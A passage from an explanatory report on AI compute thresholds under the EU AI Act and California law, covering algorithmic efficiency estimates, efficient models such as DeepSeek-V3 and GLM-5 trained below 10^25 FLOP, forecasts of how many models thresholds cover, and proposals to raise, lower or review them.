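| 6× | Ho and colleagues, capability scale | 1.3 years |
| 10× | Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 1 year |
| 16× | Scher, median for followers, 2023–2025 | 10 months |
| 60× | Scher, weighted average for followers | 7 months |

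Ho's 80% interval alone runs from 3.3 years to seven months. The estimates differ partly because the studies measured different things. The slowest rate comes from training runs that used at most a millionth of the compute in the EU's threshold, and it excludes post-training, so it probably understates what a large developer can achieve. The fastest rate describes followers who may have learned from stronger models, and a few unusual models can change it substantially.

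The faster rates are more relevant to a company reproducing a capability that others already sell or publish, especially if it can train on their models' outputs. A developer without such help would probably take longer. Whitfill's correction would make the time much longer, because at 1.13× a year a tenfold fall takes nearly 19 years. However, the correction applies only to pre-training and rests on a single comparison of exponents.

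## What has happened to models and thresholds since

Since the 2023 paper, several developers have matched models trained with far more compute while staying below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Leading companies have also kept increasing their training compute, so more models now exceed the threshold. Critics now say the threshold misses dangerous models and covers too many harmless ones.

### Capable models below the threshold

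The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and only those count towards training compute. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, a third of the EU's threshold.

V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, had scored 88.6%. Training Llama took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study that Heim co-wrote for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. V3 achieved nearly the same score with less than a tenth of that compute. Many models scored close to the top of MMLU by then, so similar scores could hide a real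 difference in ability, but on a set of competition mathematics problems V3 scored 90.2% to Llama's 73.8%.

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the parameters of R1, a reasoning model based on V3. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had previewed only four months earlier. DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training at $294,000, about 5% of the cost of V3's main training run, so R1 also stayed far below the threshold.

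A newer model, GLM-5, comes closer to the threshold. The Chinese company Z.ai released it in February 2026. It has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It solved 77.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 74.9% when it came out six months earlier. The compute estimate for GLM-5 leaves out reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data. The EU's definition includes both, so the full count could be nearer to 10^25.

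DeepSeek and Z.ai followed other developers in each of these cases, which fits Pilz and colleagues' claim that the biggest spenders usually reach new capabilities first. But the delay was short. A government that learned of o1's abilities from the September preview would have had four months to prepare for a freely available equivalent.

Much smaller models may be enough for some kinds of harm. In *Small models, big threats*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Puri (2026) studied models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which Puri calls "low-compute" because they can run on cheap hardware. They also tend to fall below the legal thresholds, since even a model with 30 billion parameters would need more than 55 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

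Puri collected scores for over 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to average 35% on six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then breaks past disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns into separate tasks, such as writing a post or generating an image, and estimates the computing power needed to repeat each campaign with small models. Ten Nvidia V100s, older chips that Puri says cost a few thousand dollars in total on eBay, would provide more computing power than the upper estimate for any of the campaigns.

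These simulations test whether an attacker has the resources to run the models, and Puri concedes that no one has fully proved that models of this size are good enough for the job. The harms are also less extreme than the catastrophes that California's law addresses. But the study gives a practical reason why lowering compute limits would not solve the problem. Puri profiled ordinary uses of AI, including protein structure prediction and the training of recommendation systems, and each needed more computing power than any of the campaigns, so a limit lowered far enough to stop the attackers would block these uses first.

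### The lead at the frontier

If the performance effect holds, leaders will stay ahead even as others reproduce their earlier work. One check is how long open-weight models, whose parameters are published, take to match the best model of any kind. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that this lag had averaged about three months since 2023. Its estimate a year earlier was about one year, but it had based that on individual benchmarks and the later figure on a combined capability scale, so the difference is poor evidence that the gap is closing. In December 2026 the best open-weight models are still some months behind.

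The lag is an imperfect test of the paper because a developer that publishes its model's parameters may still have a lot of compute. Meta used more compute to train Llama 3.1 than OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4. But EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the training compute of leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 150 times the estimate for GLM-5. If a gap that large gives a lead of only some months, followers must be gaining a great deal from better methods, from the leaders' published work or from training on the leaders' outputs.

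A lead of a few months can still be useful if the leader notices a danger and warns others. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave it only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. On 9 June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

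This looks much like the critical period that Pilz, Heim and Brown described, in which a leading developer finds a dangerous capability and lets defenders use it first. This comparison is an interpretation, because their paper came out more than two years before the episode. The public release in June didn't necessarily end the period, because the safeguards were meant to keep attackers from using the dangerous part of the capability. A competitor's model without such safeguards would end it.

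Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. If other leading developers kept to that trend, they would have caught up by about November. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better in practice at finding flaws, which is what defenders most needed from it. Anthropic made these decisions itself, before the EU could enforce its rules, so the case provides little evidence on whether a compute threshold would have led to the same delay.

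### How many models the thresholds cover

Followers train good models below 10^25 FLOP, but growing investment pushes other models above it, including many no longer near the frontier. Kumar and Manning forecast this growth in April 2025, starting from the total compute available for AI. They assumed this total would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of the 6.3-fold growth in their historical data and a more cautious outside forecast of 3.4-fold. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

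Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest training run used about 90% of training compute, and those in the next factor of ten used about 9%. They assumed that this pattern would continue. The largest run's share was uncertain, so they drew it from a range of 5% to 50%. They then filled each size class with models until its compute ran out, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives their median results.

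| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP at year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP at year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

For 2023, the method gave a median of four models above 10^25, which was the true number. For the end of 2024 it gave 23, and Epoch AI counted 24. By April 2025 Epoch AI had counted about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. Other forecasts are far less precise. Erben and colleagues extrapolated the number of models above 10^25 to three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across those dates, the lowest bound of their intervals is 25 and the highest is 2,007.

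Not all of these models would fall under the EU's rules. Some developers release models only outside the EU, and a few large models that generate images or video may not count as general-purpose. But companies that modify someone else's model may have duties of their own, and Kumar and Manning's data omit models that attracted little notice.

The number of models matters because someone has to assess them. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. At the median forecast of the number of models for the end of 2026, that would be about one person for every two models.

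A relative threshold, which moves with the largest training run, would keep the workload steady, but Erben and colleagues see problems with it. Developers could not be sure in advance whether a planned model would be covered, and a leading company could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose about its own training. The largest runs now use about 10^27 FLOP, so a threshold ten times lower would be at 10^26 and would miss efficient followers such as GLM-5.

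### Raising the threshold or lowering it

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against fixed thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small recent models often outperform much larger old ones, and methods applied after training, such as letting a model use tools or reason for longer, make it more capable but add little to the training compute total. Hooker concludes that current thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", and recommends thresholds that adjust as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

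Heim and Koessler, writing at about the same time, accept most of these facts but still defend a threshold as a first filter. They and Hooker both reject a threshold that never changes and want evidence besides compute, but they disagree about whether a crude filter is worth having in the meantime. DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5 support Hooker's position if the aim is to find every model with a given capability. These models are less of a problem for Heim and Koessler, who are mainly concerned with models that go beyond the existing frontier.

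Even a first filter burdens providers when it picks out the wrong models, because a provider whose model crosses the EU's threshold takes on duties immediately. EconoTimes reports that David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, made a similar complaint on 30 November 2026 about a proposed American cutoff of 10^25 FLOP. He said it would burden smaller firms and independent developers, while rich companies could absorb the costs more easily.

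Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that the lower threshold would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They want the law to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for regulators to examine properly. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the higher threshold would reduce the number of models covered at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24.

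To keep covering a particular capability as efficiency improves, a regulator has to lower the threshold, so a regulator who raises it gives up on following any particular capability. But lowering the threshold also brings in many other models. In 2023, four models in Kumar and Manning's data exceeded 10^25 FLOP, while 19 exceeded 10^24 and 54 exceeded 10^23. Most of the additional models would have been old or inefficient. A rule could exclude them by date, but Erben and colleagues warn that this would make the law much more complicated.

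A single threshold cannot both target frontier models and cover older capabilities as they spread. Erben and colleagues would target the frontier and leave older capabilities mainly to other rules, lowering the threshold only as a last resort. They suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, based on how many models it covers, what recent models can do and how fast efficiency is improving. For the longer term, they lean towards a permanent expert body that would assess the threshold continuously. They also propose investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, which could expose false reports and would draw attention to efficient models such as V3.

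Their approach depends on the leaders' compute growing faster than algorithms improve. Erben and colleagues think it does, with training compute growing four- to fivefold a year, but they stress how uncertain the estimates of algorithmic progress are. Several later estimates of that progress, including Ho's best guess of 10× a year, are higher than this growth in compute. Erben and colleagues also describe a worse possibility, in which developers stop training larger base models and instead improve old ones with later training that takes little compute. Compute thresholds would then no longer give advance warning of new capabilities.

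### Limits on efficiency research

Barnett considers a much stricter law, an international ban on training above a compute threshold. A reporting rule can still be useful if it misses some models, but a ban meant to prevent catastrophe fails if anyone trains even one catastrophically dangerous model below the threshold. Barnett concludes that the ban would also have to restrict research into more efficient training.

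Barnett's plan requires governments to move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. Better algorithms would undermine this, because a dangerous training run would eventually fit on a small group of chips that nobody monitors. Progress in distributed training, which links chips in different places, would also undermine it by letting a developer combine many small groups. The plan therefore restricts research on both distributed training and general AI capabilities. Barnett thinks that without some limits of this kind, governments could not hold back AI progress for more than a few months.

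Such limits would be hard to enforce. Inspectors could track researchers and interview them regularly about their work, and Barnett thinks a secret programme would be easier to notice because few people can advance the frontier. But researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections, and states may not let rivals look into classified projects. If AI systems can do the research themselves, watching human researchers achieves much less. Barnett also thinks algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse, so governments would have to act before the dangerous methods existed.

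Barnett therefore treats research moratoria, which Pilz and colleagues had suggested as a possibility, as necessary for a lasting ban. The argument is much weaker against the EU's threshold.

### Official reviews of the thresholds

The European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't require reopening the AI Act. It has considered doing so for more than a year. In September 2025, MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported that national governments would be briefed on plans for an update. The following April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged it to act and tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within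 months.

The Council and Parliament adopted amendments to the Act itself on 29 May 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because technical standards were late. The compute threshold was still 10^25 in September. Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object to a delegated act, so even a new threshold adopted in December 2026 would be unlikely to apply before March 2027.

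The European Commission can also designate some models below the threshold individually. In preliminary guidance on AI agents, it explains that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in these decisions. Designation could therefore cover an efficient model that the compute threshold alone would not, but officials must first notice the model and justify designating it.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The legislature would have to pass any new definition. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports the law's limited scope but expects a fixed threshold of 10^26 to miss efficient new models while still covering older, inefficient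 ones.
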